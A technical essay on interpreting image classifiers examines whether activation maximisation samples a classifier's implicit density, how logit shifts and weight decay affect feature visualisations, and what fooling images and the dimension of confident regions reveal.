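The maximising image, measured from mid-grey, then differs from the input gradient at that image only in contrast. Xie and colleagues derive a closely related result for their own model, in which the image at each local peak equals its reconstruction from the features it activates.

Activation maximisation does not need a finite Z. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, make the general point that minimising an energy can give a usable answer even when the energy defines no probability distribution, provided a minimum exists. The search for a "banana" image can therefore work even when the result isn't the peak of any distribution.

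### Langevin sampling and activation maximisation

Langevin sampling draws images from a density using only its score. Each step moves the image a little way up the gradient and adds fresh random noise ξ, drawn from a standard Gaussian for every pixel:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇ log p(x_t|y) + √(2η) ξ_t

With the identity above, the score becomes the input-gradient of the logit:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇ f_y(x_t) + √(2η) ξ_t

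Activation maximisation without a prior uses

x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇ f_y(x_t)

The only difference is the noise, which makes a sufficiently long run with very small steps visit images in proportion to their density. Without noise, gradient ascent continues until the gradient vanishes, usually at a local mode.

The noise can also have a standard deviation s between 0 and √(2η). The procedure then approximately samples from a density proportional to exp(f_y(x)/T), where T = s²/(2η) acts as a temperature. At T = 1 the samples come from the class density itself. Lowering T concentrates them around the density's peaks, and at T = 0 the procedure is gradient ascent without noise.

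Practical samplers are approximate. Dai and Du point out that any finite step size biases the samples, and that an extra test to accept or reject each proposed step removes the bias. Grathwohl and colleagues note that researchers often set the step size and the noise separately, which makes training faster but biases the sampler further.

Dai and colleagues had already sampled from a trained classifier in 2014. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the image like a particle with momentum and so explores faster than Langevin sampling. Using a Gaussian reference distribution, they produced images for output classes and inner units of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They describe the samples as meaningful and varied but did not measure how closely the samples resembled photographs.

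### Are the usual recipes biased samplers?

Srinivas and Fleuret apply the comparison to published visualisation methods. In their view, the method of Simonyan and colleagues recovers modes of the implicit density because it climbs the logit without noise. Later methods add image priors, which pull the result towards natural images, and jitter (small random shifts), which acts as structured noise in the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore describe these methods as biased ways of sampling from the density, so they doubt that the pictures help much in interpreting the decision rule.

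Simonyan and colleagues also used an L2 penalty, so their images are closer to modes of the class density multiplied by a Gaussian. Jitter is a poor substitute for Langevin noise because it changes the image only through the gradient, so its effect is proportional to the step size η, whereas Langevin noise is proportional to √η. As the steps get smaller, the effect of jitter averages out and the updates follow the gradient of the average score over all shifts. Most recipes are therefore better described as searching for a mode of an altered density than as sampling.

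Nguyen and colleagues also describe activation maximisation as a kind of sampling, but they divide it up differently. Their update is

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∇ log p(y|x_t) + ε₂ ∇ log p(x_t) + ε₃ ξ_t

Here p(y|x) comes from the classifier, while p(x) is a separate image prior that the analyst supplies. Their classification of earlier methods shows how rarely these include noise:

| Method | ε₁ (class) | ε₂ (prior) | ε₃ (noise) |
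|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 penalty | 1 | λ | 0 |
| Blurring, total variation, jitter | above 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| Search within an image generator, first version | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Search within an image generator, later version | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 |

In the two generator methods the search changes the generator's input instead of the pixels.

The accounts also differ over the first term. Nguyen and colleagues regard the gradient of the log-probability as the correct one, although most recipes use the gradient of the logit. They add that maximising the logit for "hartebeest", an antelope, tends to raise the logit for the similar "impala" as well, so the image may not show what is particular to the hartebeest. The joint density gives an exact relation between the two choices:

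f_y(x) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) + log Z

Here p(x) is the density implicit in the classifier, not an added prior. Increasing the logit therefore increases the sum of a term from the decision rule and a term from this density.

The first term, the log-probability of the class, cannot exceed zero because a probability cannot exceed one. Suppose a search starts from image A, with a cat logit of 2 and a cat probability of 66.5%, and ends with a logit of 12. The log-probability can rise by at most 0.41, so at least 9.59 of the ten points come from log p(x). If a classifier with 1,000 classes starts by assigning them equal probabilities, the log-probability can rise by up to 6.9 points, but any further rise in the logit must come from log p(x), which softmax does not constrain.

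This supports Srinivas and Fleuret's argument more strongly than the resemblance to Langevin sampling does. But the pictures may still tell us something about classification, because in a particular trained network, the features that raise the cat logit may also be the ones that separate cats from dogs. The algebra allows this but doesn't guarantee it.

### Why a mode need not look like a sample

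The mismatch in the coin example also arises for images, and a standard Gaussian in 150,528 dimensions shows how large it can be. The origin represents a uniformly grey image, and each pixel value varies around grey with a standard deviation of one. The density is highest at the origin, so the grey image is the mode. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 150,528 squared values that average one each, so typical samples lie about √150,528 ≈ 388 units away.

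The density at the origin is about e^75,264 times the density at a typical sample, but there is hardly any room near the origin. The probability of landing at distance r is proportional to

r^150,527 · exp(−r²/2)

The first factor measures the volume at that distance, and the second is the density. Their product peaks at r ≈ 388, and fewer than one sample in 10,000 falls outside the range from 385 to 391. The thickness of this shell does not grow with the number of dimensions, by the Gaussian annulus theorem, which *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) states in general form.

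Noiseless gradient ascent and Langevin sampling produce very different images. The log-density here is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, so its gradient is −x. With a step size of 0.01, noiseless ascent moves the image 1% of the way towards grey at each step and approaches the blank image. Langevin sampling also adds noise about 55 units long at each step, while the gradient step at a typical distance is only about 4 units long. The image continues to look like random noise and settles about 389 units from the origin, one unit too far because the steps have finite size.

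Densities learned from real images behave similarly. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) cites a generative model trained on small pictures of clothing. An entirely black image had the highest density of all the inputs tested, yet the model was never seen to generate one.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for high-density images. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in stages. They stopped at various stages and steered the rest of the process towards the densest completion instead of a random one. This produced blank images when they started from heavy noise, cartoon-like drawings from moderate noise, and blurry pictures from light noise, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image also raised its estimated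 density. On a collection of faces, the estimated density had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained. Their method only approximates the densest completion, but ordinary sampling did not produce images of such high density.

These high-density images are plainer than photographs, but unpenalised ascent on a classifier tends to produce high-frequency noise, so the difference between modes and samples probably does not explain that noise.

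The mode also depends on how the image is encoded. Image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale. Converting to physical light intensity stretches some ranges of values and compresses others, which changes the density per unit of volume and can make a different image the mode. Samples from the density would still show the same pictures after conversion. Linear changes of coordinates, such as a Fourier transform, don't change which image is the mode.

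Nalisnick and colleagues suggest checking whether an image's log-density is close to the average for the training data, rather than whether it is high. For a single class, the unknown log Z_y cancels in this comparison, so an analyst could make it using logits alone. If the class density fits real photographs, a feature visualisation whose logit is far above theirs is not a typical sample. A logit close to theirs would not show that it is typical, because many unrelated images can share the same value.

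Grathwohl and colleagues propose a different check, which treats a large gradient as a sign that an image is atypical. They expect the density to change quickly around an image that has high density but is atypical. With their models, this check detected unfamiliar images better than the density itself did. It fails for the Gaussian, where the gradient is zero at the mode and has a length of about 388 at a typical sample. Activation maximisation that runs to completion also ends where the gradient is close to zero, so the check would not flag its images.

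### What the algebra leaves open

When pixel values are bounded, the construction works for any classifier, even an untrained one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the resulting density resembles that of real images.

Ordinary training does not settle it. As *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) sets out, the standard classification objective (cross-entropy) determines only the differences between logits. For an ideal classifier these are

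f_i(x) − f_j(x) = log(π_i p_i(x)) − log(π_j p_j(x))

where π_i is the share of class i in the data and p_i is its true density. The paper gets a usable density from this by adding an extra class of artificial noise whose density is known. The difference between a real class's logit and the noise logit then equals the log-density of the real class minus that of the noise, plus a constant. If the noise is uniform, its log-density is constant too, and the difference gives the class log-density directly. A standard ImageNet classifier has no such class.

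In a small experiment, a classifier became more accurate while its density got worse. In *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, Bridle describes a network that sorts vowels into ten classes using two measurements of each sound. The logit for class j is −‖x − m_j‖², where m_j is an adjustable centre, so activation maximisation would find m_j. Placing each centre at the average of its class gives the best fit to the data within each class, and with these centres the network classified 68% of new vowels correctly. Training it to tell the classes apart raised accuracy to 78% but moved the centres away from those averages, so activation maximisation would no longer produce the average example of a vowel.

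*Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) derives an approximate score from a frozen speech classifier by differentiating the implicit log p(x). The final score for generating speech instead comes from a second network, which takes the classifier's activations and their gradients as input and learns the score from data.

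## Does the image that maximises a logit show how the classifier decides?

Softmax output depends only on the differences between logits, but activation maximisation usually increases one logit without regard to the others. Srinivas and Fleuret base their objection on this mismatch.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Take any function g that gives each image a number, and add it to every logit of a classifier, so that f̃_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x). The new probabilities are

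exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = e^g exp(f_i) / (e^g Σ_j exp(f_j)) = p(i|x)

The factor e^g cancels. The training loss for an image with label y is the cross-entropy, −log p(y|x), so it stays the same too. But the gradient of each logit becomes

∇f̃_i = ∇f_i + ∇g

and the image that maximises the logit generally changes with it.

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit can put a logit's maximum at any image x₀ without changing the probabilities the classifier gives. For example, if g(x) = −f_banana(x) − ‖x − x₀‖², the new banana logit is −‖x − x₀‖², which peaks at x₀ even if x₀ is a photograph of a lorry. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves that softmax stays the same only if every logit shifts by the same amount, so two classifiers with the same decision rule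 can differ in their logits only by some g.

Such a g can be simple. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) constructs one by adding the same amount to every class's weight for one feature in the last layer, which makes g proportional to that feature's activation. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered the classifier VGG19 in a way that left its outputs unchanged but badly distorted the saliency maps based on logits.

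Activation maximisation with an image prior maximises f_i(x) − λR(x), where f_i is the logit for class i and λR(x) is the prior's penalty on image x. Subtracting λR(x) from every logit gives a second classifier that makes the same decisions, and maximising its logit for class i without a penalty gives the same image. The decision rule therefore gives no reason to prefer one penalty over another, or over none.

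The split of the logit from the density reading also follows from the softmax formula alone:

f_i(x) = log p(i|x) + log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The first term is the decision rule, which g leaves alone. The second, which equals log p(x) + log Z in the density reading, is shared by all classes and rises by exactly g. The gradient splits in the same way, and the part from the decision rule is

∇ log p(i|x) = (1 − p_i) (∇f_i − a_i)

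where p_i is short for p(i|x) and a_i is the average gradient of the other logits, weighted by their probabilities. When the classifier is 99% sure of class i, the factor in front is 0.01. From then on the search mostly follows the shared term, unless the other logits have much larger gradients.

### An example with one pixel

Suppose an image is a single number x between −4 and 4, and there are two classes, A and B. In all three models below, the logits satisfy f_B − f_A = 2x, so p(B|x) = σ(2x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). All three therefore choose B whenever x is positive, with the same probability at any given x.

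| Model | f_B | f_A | Maximiser of f_B | p(B) at that point | Maximiser of p(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −(x − 1)²/2 | −(x + 1)²/2 | 1 | 88% | 4 |
| 2 | x | −x | 4 | 99.97% | 4 |
| 3 | x − 10(x + 3)² | −x − 10(x + 3)² | −2.95 | 0.3% | 4 |

Model 3 is model 2 with g(x) = −10(x + 3)² added to both logits. The slope of f_B is then 1 − 20(x + 3), which is zero at x = −2.95, so f_B is largest there. Someone who saw only this maximiser would take −2.95 for the ideal B, although the model assigns class A a probability above 99% there.

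Suppose the data come from two equally common groups, A centred on −1 and B centred on 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Then σ(2x) is the correct probability of B, so all three models reach the best possible accuracy, about 84%, and accuracy cannot distinguish them. The logit peaks at a typical B only in model 1. In every model, x = 4 maximises the probability and lies on B's side of the boundary, but it is three standard deviations from the average B. None of these maximisers is at the boundary itself, x = 0, where the decision changes.

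The images for two classes do jointly contain some information that g cannot remove. In model 3, f_A peaks at −3.05. Both peaks are deep in A's territory, but B's is slightly further to the right, and this has to be so. If x_A and x_B are the true maximisers, then f_B(x_B) ≥ f_B(x_A) and f_A(x_A) ≥ f_A(x_B). Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

f_B(x_B) − f_A(x_B) ≥ f_B(x_A) − f_A(x_A)

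So the classifier favours B over A at least as strongly for B's image as for A's, whatever g is. The same holds if both searches use the same penalty. This guarantee is weak because it only ranks the two images and assumes that both searches find the global maximum, which they often don't.

### What to maximise instead

An analyst can remove g by choosing a target that depends only on differences between logits. For targets that are functions of p_i, the last column of the table gives the factor that multiplies ∇f_i − a_i in the gradient when p_i is 0.1%, 50% and 99.9%.

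| Target | What it measures | Does g affect it? | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, f_i | The log-probability plus the shared term | Yes | – |
| Probability, p_i | How sure the classifier is of class i | No | 0.001, 0.25, 0.001 |
| Log-probability, log p_i | The same, on a log scale | No | 0.999, 0.5, 0.001 |
| Log-odds, log(p_i / (1 − p_i)) | Class i against all other classes together | No | 1, 1, 1 |
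| Logit difference, f_i − f_j | Class i against one rival, j | No | – |

The probability, the log-probability and the log-odds have the same maximiser, because whenever one of them rises, so do the others. But their gradients are very different, which matters for a gradient search. With 1,000 classes, a search that starts from noise may begin near p_i = 0.1%, where the probability is almost flat. The log-probability has a useful gradient there but flattens out, or saturates, as p_i approaches 100%. The log-odds avoids both problems. If the search includes a penalty, the penalty dominates wherever the gradient is small and pulls the image towards grey or smoothness.

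Simonyan and colleagues got poor results when they maximised the class probability instead of the logit, which they attributed to the search lowering the other classes' scores. Saturation could also explain those results, and so could the loss of the shared term, if that term contributes much of what makes the images recognisable. Their paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Lowering the other classes' scores is also part of how the classifier decides. A feature that rules out "dog" is a real reason for answering "cat", even if it depicts a cat poorly. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the log-probability to the logit for much the same reason. *Score-CAM* (2019), which presents a saliency method, illustrates the difference with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The map based on the "cat" logit highlighted both animals, while the map based on the probability singled out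 the cat, even though the network gave "dog" a higher probability. This is only one photograph, but the result is what one would expect if the logit includes a term common to all classes.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens in training when the correct logit leads all the others by more than about 16. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard code for the loss then rounds the gradient for the correct logit to exactly zero, while the gradients for the other logits stay tiny but non-zero. A search that maximises the log-probability through the same code would from that point on change the image only to lower the other logits, which Simonyan and his co-authors wanted to avoid. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provides replacement code without this error.

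The logit difference suits narrower questions, such as what makes the classifier label an image "hartebeest" rather than "impala". But it can be large for an image that the classifier labels as neither. If the logits for hartebeest, impala and teapot are 0, −20 and 10, the difference between the first two is 20, but the classifier outputs "teapot".

Srinivas and Fleuret also question the gradient of the loss, which g doesn't affect. They add a low, rapid sine wave to the loss. With a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 1,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change each entry of the gradient by up to 1. They also point out that the loss and its gradient are close to zero for images the classifier is sure about, so small disturbances left over from training can swamp the gradient.

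This is a more serious problem for a saliency map, which relies on the gradient at one image, than for activation maximisation, which looks for a peak. In the one-pixel example, lowering log p(B|x) by at most 0.02 at chosen points can move its maximiser from 4 to anywhere above about 1.94, but not into the region classified as A, where g moved the logit's maximiser. But a real classifier may be nearly certain about an enormous variety of images, so small changes in its probabilities could still make the maximising image very different.

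### Trained networks are not arbitrary

The best reply to the argument about g is that nobody trains a network to include it. A real classifier's logits come from a particular training procedure, which may determine the part shared by all the logits even though the loss doesn't.

The last layer computes f_i(x) = w_i · h(x) + b_i, where h(x) lists the activations of the layer below, w_i is the weight vector of class i, and b_i is a constant called the bias. For an image with label y, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit i is

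p_i − [i = y]

where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Added up over all classes, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. The gradient for the weight vector w_i is the same number times h(x), so these gradients also add up to zero. A step of gradient descent moves the individual weight vectors but not their average, w̄.

Most training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the average after t steps is

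w̄_t = (1 − ηλ)^t w̄_0

Training on the labels never restores w̄, so weight decay gradually shrinks it towards zero. The average logit for an image is w̄ · h(x) + b̄, where b̄ is the average bias. As w̄ shrinks, the average logit approaches b̄, which is the same for every image. Because w̄ doesn't depend on the image, this applies to the strange images that a search passes through as well as to photographs, unless the image's activations are extremely large.

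This can happen quickly. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used an initial learning rate of 0.05, a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. In the usual implementation, this momentum multiplies the effect of both the gradient and the decay by about ten. At the initial learning rate, with 128 images per step, w̄ would halve about every 2,800 steps, or seven passes through the 50,000 training images. Because they later reduced the learning rate, about 1% of w̄ would remain after all 200 passes.

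Several authors have published parts of this argument. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves that the gradients add up to zero and that plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, leaves the average vector unchanged. The paper is about language models, whose output layer has the same form. The documentation for the programming language Racket discusses softmax regression, a classifier with only this one layer. It explains that adding the same vector to every class's coefficients changes no probability, and that a penalty resolves this ambiguity by favouring the smallest coefficients. In its example, two classes get nearly equal and opposite weights on one input, instead of zero for one class and twice as much for the other.

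Zhu and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified network in which the activations h can take any values. If the classes are equally large and there are at least as many activations as classes, the weight vectors that minimise cross-entropy plus weight decay have equal lengths, have equal angles between them and add up to zero. The biases are also equal. The weights of their ResNet-18 networks approached this arrangement late in training with three optimisers. None of these works applies the result to feature visualisations, so only the algebra supports that step.

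### What weight decay restores

If the average logit is constant, then each logit is fixed by the probabilities, apart from that constant:

f_i(x) = log p(i|x) − (1/K) Σ_j log p(j|x) + constant

where K is the number of classes. This is a centred log-probability. Two networks with the same probabilities and the same constant have the same logits, so no freedom to add g remains. For such a network, Srinivas and Fleuret go too far in calling the logit meaningless on its own, because the image that maximises it depends only on the decision rule.

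Even when centred, a logit doesn't measure the probability of its class. The centred logit of class i is the unweighted average of log(p_i / p_j) over all classes j. With three classes, an image with centred logits 5, 6 and −11 has a higher first logit than an image with 4, −2 and −2. But the first class has a probability of 27% for the first image and 99.5% for the second.

Centring weights all classes equally, so when there are many classes, a close rival has little effect on the centred logit. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives hartebeest and impala a probability of about 50% each. Adding a generic antelope body raises both logits by 10, while adding the hartebeest's distinctive horns raises only the hartebeest logit, by 5. The body increases the centred hartebeest logit by 9.98 but leaves the probability near 50%. The horns increase the centred logit by just under 5 and raise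 the probability to 99.3%. A search that maximises the centred logit would therefore gain more from the body, although only the horns separate the two classes. Nguyen and colleagues describe this hartebeest problem, and subtracting the mean logit does not remove it.

With two classes, the centred logit is half the log-odds, so it has the same maximiser as the probability. In the one-pixel example, centring turns all three models into model 2, and the input that maximises B's logit moves to the edge, x = 4. The logits of model 1 matched the true density of the data because both contained the term −x²/2, which falls as x moves away from the centre of the data. Centring removes this term. In this example, weight decay therefore makes the logit a better guide to the decision rule and a worse model of the data. The same may not hold for photographs, where the classes differ in more complicated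 ways and the differences between logits may retain more of the density.

### When the shared part survives

The popular optimiser Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the steps don't add up to zero across classes even though the gradients do, and the average class vector drifts. In the smallest language model that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained, the average vector ended up 82% as long as a typical class vector when they used the most data. This fell to 3% when they modified Adam to scale the steps for all classes equally. They attribute the drift to the very uneven frequencies of words. ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so the drift should be smaller there, but weight decay would have to counteract it throughout training.

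The rounding error that Liu and colleagues describe can also create a shared part. Once the gradient for the correct logit drops to zero, the gradients no longer sum to zero, and the average vector starts to grow. This happened in networks they trained on CIFAR-10 for a very long time without weight decay. In one case even the logits of the correct classes became strongly negative. Subtracting the average gradient at each step prevented the sudden jumps in the loss that otherwise followed.

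Some language models are also trained with z-loss, a penalty on the square of log Σ_j exp(f_j). *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) shows that this penalty, unlike cross-entropy, depends on the part shared by all the logits. If training an image classifier with z-loss drove the penalty to zero, log Σ_j exp(f_j) would be zero on the training images, and each logit would equal the log-probability of its class. This might not hold for the images that activation maximisation produces.

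Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from the logits of ImageNet classifiers, then added the same number to all 1,000 logits. With a robust classifier, meaning one trained to keep its answer under small worst-case changes to the image, this mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. The effect was weaker with a standard ResNet-152. Sharpening the photographs themselves also shifted each network's logits together, by much more in the robust classifier. The researchers point out that training does not encourage a classifier to behave like this.

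The average logit of a trained network can therefore depend on the image, though perhaps not much. Teterwak and colleagues shifted the standard network's logits by at most 0.1. They report that larger shifts destroyed the content of its reconstructions, which suggests that such shifts were rare in the generator's training data. By their figures, each logit typically varies by about 1.3 among photographs of the same class. But these measurements concern photographs, and maximising a logit may produce images with a much larger average logit.

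Analysts can avoid the uncertainty by removing the part that all the class vectors share. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtract the average vector from every class vector after each training step, which leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. Doing this once to a trained image classifier, before maximising a logit, takes almost no computation. If the resulting image is noticeably different, the original image depended on something that does not affect the decision.

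### Units inside the network

The argument about g doesn't apply to hidden units, which don't feed directly into a softmax. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that one can mix the last hidden layer's activations with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the class weights, and get the same probabilities. In a numerical check with 32 activations and ten classes, 100 random mixtures changed no probability by more than rounding error. After such a mixture, unit 5 would respond to something else, and its feature visualisation would change. Most classifiers would need an extra layer to produce an arbitrary mixture, because they apply a function such as ReLU to each unit separately.

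An image made for a hidden unit is supposed to show what that unit responds to in the network as it stands, not how the unit affects the decision. For a unit in the last hidden layer, the class weights show that effect. If the unit has the same weight for every class, it contributes only to g and has no influence on the classifier's answer, even if its feature visualisation is perfectly accurate.

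## Does an ordinary classifier learn a density that resembles real images?

Ordinary training does not directly push a classifier to learn a density that resembles real images, because the cross-entropy loss does not measure how likely an image is. Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, start from a generative classifier, trained to maximise log p(y|x) + log p(x) for each labelled image, and drop the second term to get the ordinary objective. Any resemblance between the classifier's implicit density and real images must therefore be a by-product of the training procedure or the network's design.

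### Reasons to expect some resemblance

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the cause may be stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which updates the weights after each small batch of images. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin had shown that gradient descent with finite steps favours weights at which the loss has a small gradient. A similar effect might keep input-gradients small at the training images. Score matching, a method for fitting densities, also penalises large input-gradients, so ordinary training might do part of what score matching does without being designed to.

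Barrett and Dherin's result concerns gradients with respect to the weights, but small weight-gradients also limit the gradient with respect to the pixels. If W is the weight matrix of a fully connected first layer and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output, the weight-gradient for an image x has length ‖δ‖·‖x‖, while the input-gradient is Wᵀδ, whose length is at most ‖W‖·‖δ‖. However, this is the input-gradient of the loss, which does not change when one adds the same function g(x) to every logit. Limiting it therefore does not constrain g, and the density depends on g.

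Patel and colleagues start from the network's design instead. Their Deep Rendering Mixture Model is a recipe for making images. It picks a class y and a pose t (position and other details that don't affect the class), takes the template μ_{y,t} for that combination and adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. In the deep version, a chain of simple transformations builds the template from coarse to fine. The log-density of an image is

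log p(x|y, t) = ⟨μ_{y,t}, x⟩/σ² − ‖μ_{y,t}‖²/(2σ²) − ‖x‖²/(2σ²) + constant

where ⟨μ, x⟩ multiplies the template and the image value by value and adds up the products. Classifying an image means finding the class and pose with the highest log-density. Under the model's assumptions, this search consists of the same operations as a convolutional network. Comparing the image with a template at every position is a convolution, choosing the best position is max-pooling (keeping only the largest activation in each neighbourhood), and deciding whether the template is present at all is a ReLU.

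According to the model, activation maximisation should produce a sum of patches, each showing the object in the pose that best suits that patch, so the whole image should contain the object in several poses. The class images that Simonyan and colleagues published do look like this. Patel and colleagues report the same result from their own experiments with AlexNet, VGGNet and GoogLeNet, although they don't show the images. They regard it as strong confirmation of the model.

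It is weaker than that, because averaging over positions and searching pixel by pixel also favour repeated objects, and neither involves a generative model.

The derivation also shows how easily a classifier can lose the density. The term −‖x‖²/(2σ²) is the same for every class and pose, so the classifier can drop it without changing any answer. Without it, the score keeps rising with contrast and never peaks. The dropped term is a simple example of g, and an L2 penalty of the right strength would restore it. Patel and colleagues then extend the derivation to ordinary networks, whose weights and biases are free parameters and need not match any templates. Even if the model described photographs perfectly, training on labels could move the weights away from the templates whenever that improved classification.

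### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network labels with near certainty but that no person would recognise. They tested AlexNet and a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Most of their images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the one that the network has given the highest probability so far for each class. One version changed pixels individually, and the other evolved small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Such formulas can produce recognisable images, as people had already shown by using them to breed pictures on a public website.

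| Network | What evolves | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST digits | Formulas | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Formulas | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images for the digit network look nothing like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with images built pixel by pixel, although images for 45 of its 1,000 classes still reached 99% confidence. When formulas generated the images, its median confidence was close to its confidence on real photographs.

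Many of the AlexNet pictures contain some features of their class. The "starfish" has orange on a watery blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the search needs to produce only features that set a class apart, not everything typical of it. When they erased some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had contributed to it. They also retrained the digit network with the fooling images as an extra class, but evolution produced new images that fooled each retrained network.

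These results concern the class probability, which can be high even where the density is low. Model 1 in the one-pixel example contains the true densities of both classes, yet it gives class B a probability of 99.97% at x = 4, three standard deviations from the average B. Softmax only compares the classes with one another, so an image that is very improbable under all of them can still get a confident label if it is much less improbable under one. Fooling images therefore show that confidence is a poor guide to whether an image is plausible, but they do not show whether the logits are a better one.

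### The dimension of confident regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask how much of image space such images occupy. For each class they consider all the images to which a network gives a probability above 90% (80% on ImageNet). They collect examples with a form of activation maximisation. Each run starts from uniform noise, climbs the gradient of the log-probability while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, and stops as soon as the probability passes the threshold. From up to a million such images they calculate the participation ratio,

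PR = (Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

where λ_j is the variance of the images along the j-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the images differ along only one direction. It equals D, the number of values in an image, if they vary equally in every direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second measure, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 reached over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

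CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues required an image to have a similarity of at least 0.6 to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". Photographs typically reach only about 0.3 for a simple phrase. The ratio was over 135,000, and a string of random letters gave much the same result as a real phrase. All the sampled images looked like noise.

They conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially more images to a class than people would. They think this also explains adversarial examples, because the images assigned to a class form a region that extends in nearly every direction and therefore lies close to any image.

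They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differ in robust accuracy, the share of test images a network labels correctly under small worst-case changes. The more robust networks had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. A few of the images from these networks were recognisable. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the recognisable classes were horse, dog and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise, with ratios between 1,397 and 3,016.

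### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise?

If a continuous classifier gives an image a probability above 90%, it also gives more than 90% to every image within some small distance of it. Each confident region therefore has all D dimensions in the strict sense, even for an ideal classifier. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the collected images spread, which depends on where the search begins.

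Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its true ratio is D. In a finite sample, chance correlations between images make some variances look larger than others, and N independent noise images give approximately

PR ≈ D / (1 + D/N)

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio has a strong bias in small samples and propose a correction. Here the formula provides a benchmark for images that the search has barely changed:

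| Network | Possible maximum | Photographs | Images from the search | A million images of pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | 3,063 |
| CLIP, 32-pixel images | 3,072 | 10–11 | about 2,650 | 3,063 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 | 3,063 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | 130,834 |

The figures for the two standard classifiers are almost exactly those of pure noise. (CLIP's 135,000 for full-size images is slightly above the noise figure, and would need a sample of about 1.3 million.) This is probably because the search hardly moves from its starting point. The average squared distance between two random noise images of CIFAR-10 size is 512, but the squared distance between the start and end of the search falls towards zero for the networks with the highest ratios.

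Salvatore and colleagues also started some searches from photographs of other classes and found that the distances were slightly shorter still. They measured only distance in these runs, not the participation ratio. For the same network and class, that ratio would probably have been close to that of the photographs, so the figure of 3,060 is mostly a result of the starting noise.

The short distances mean that almost any noise image is a small step from a confident label of any class. The low ratios of the most robust networks are also informative, because the search ended far from its starting point, at a squared distance of about 600, which is more than that between two random images. The search procedure could still affect these figures, since some robust networks needed added noise or momentum to reach the threshold.

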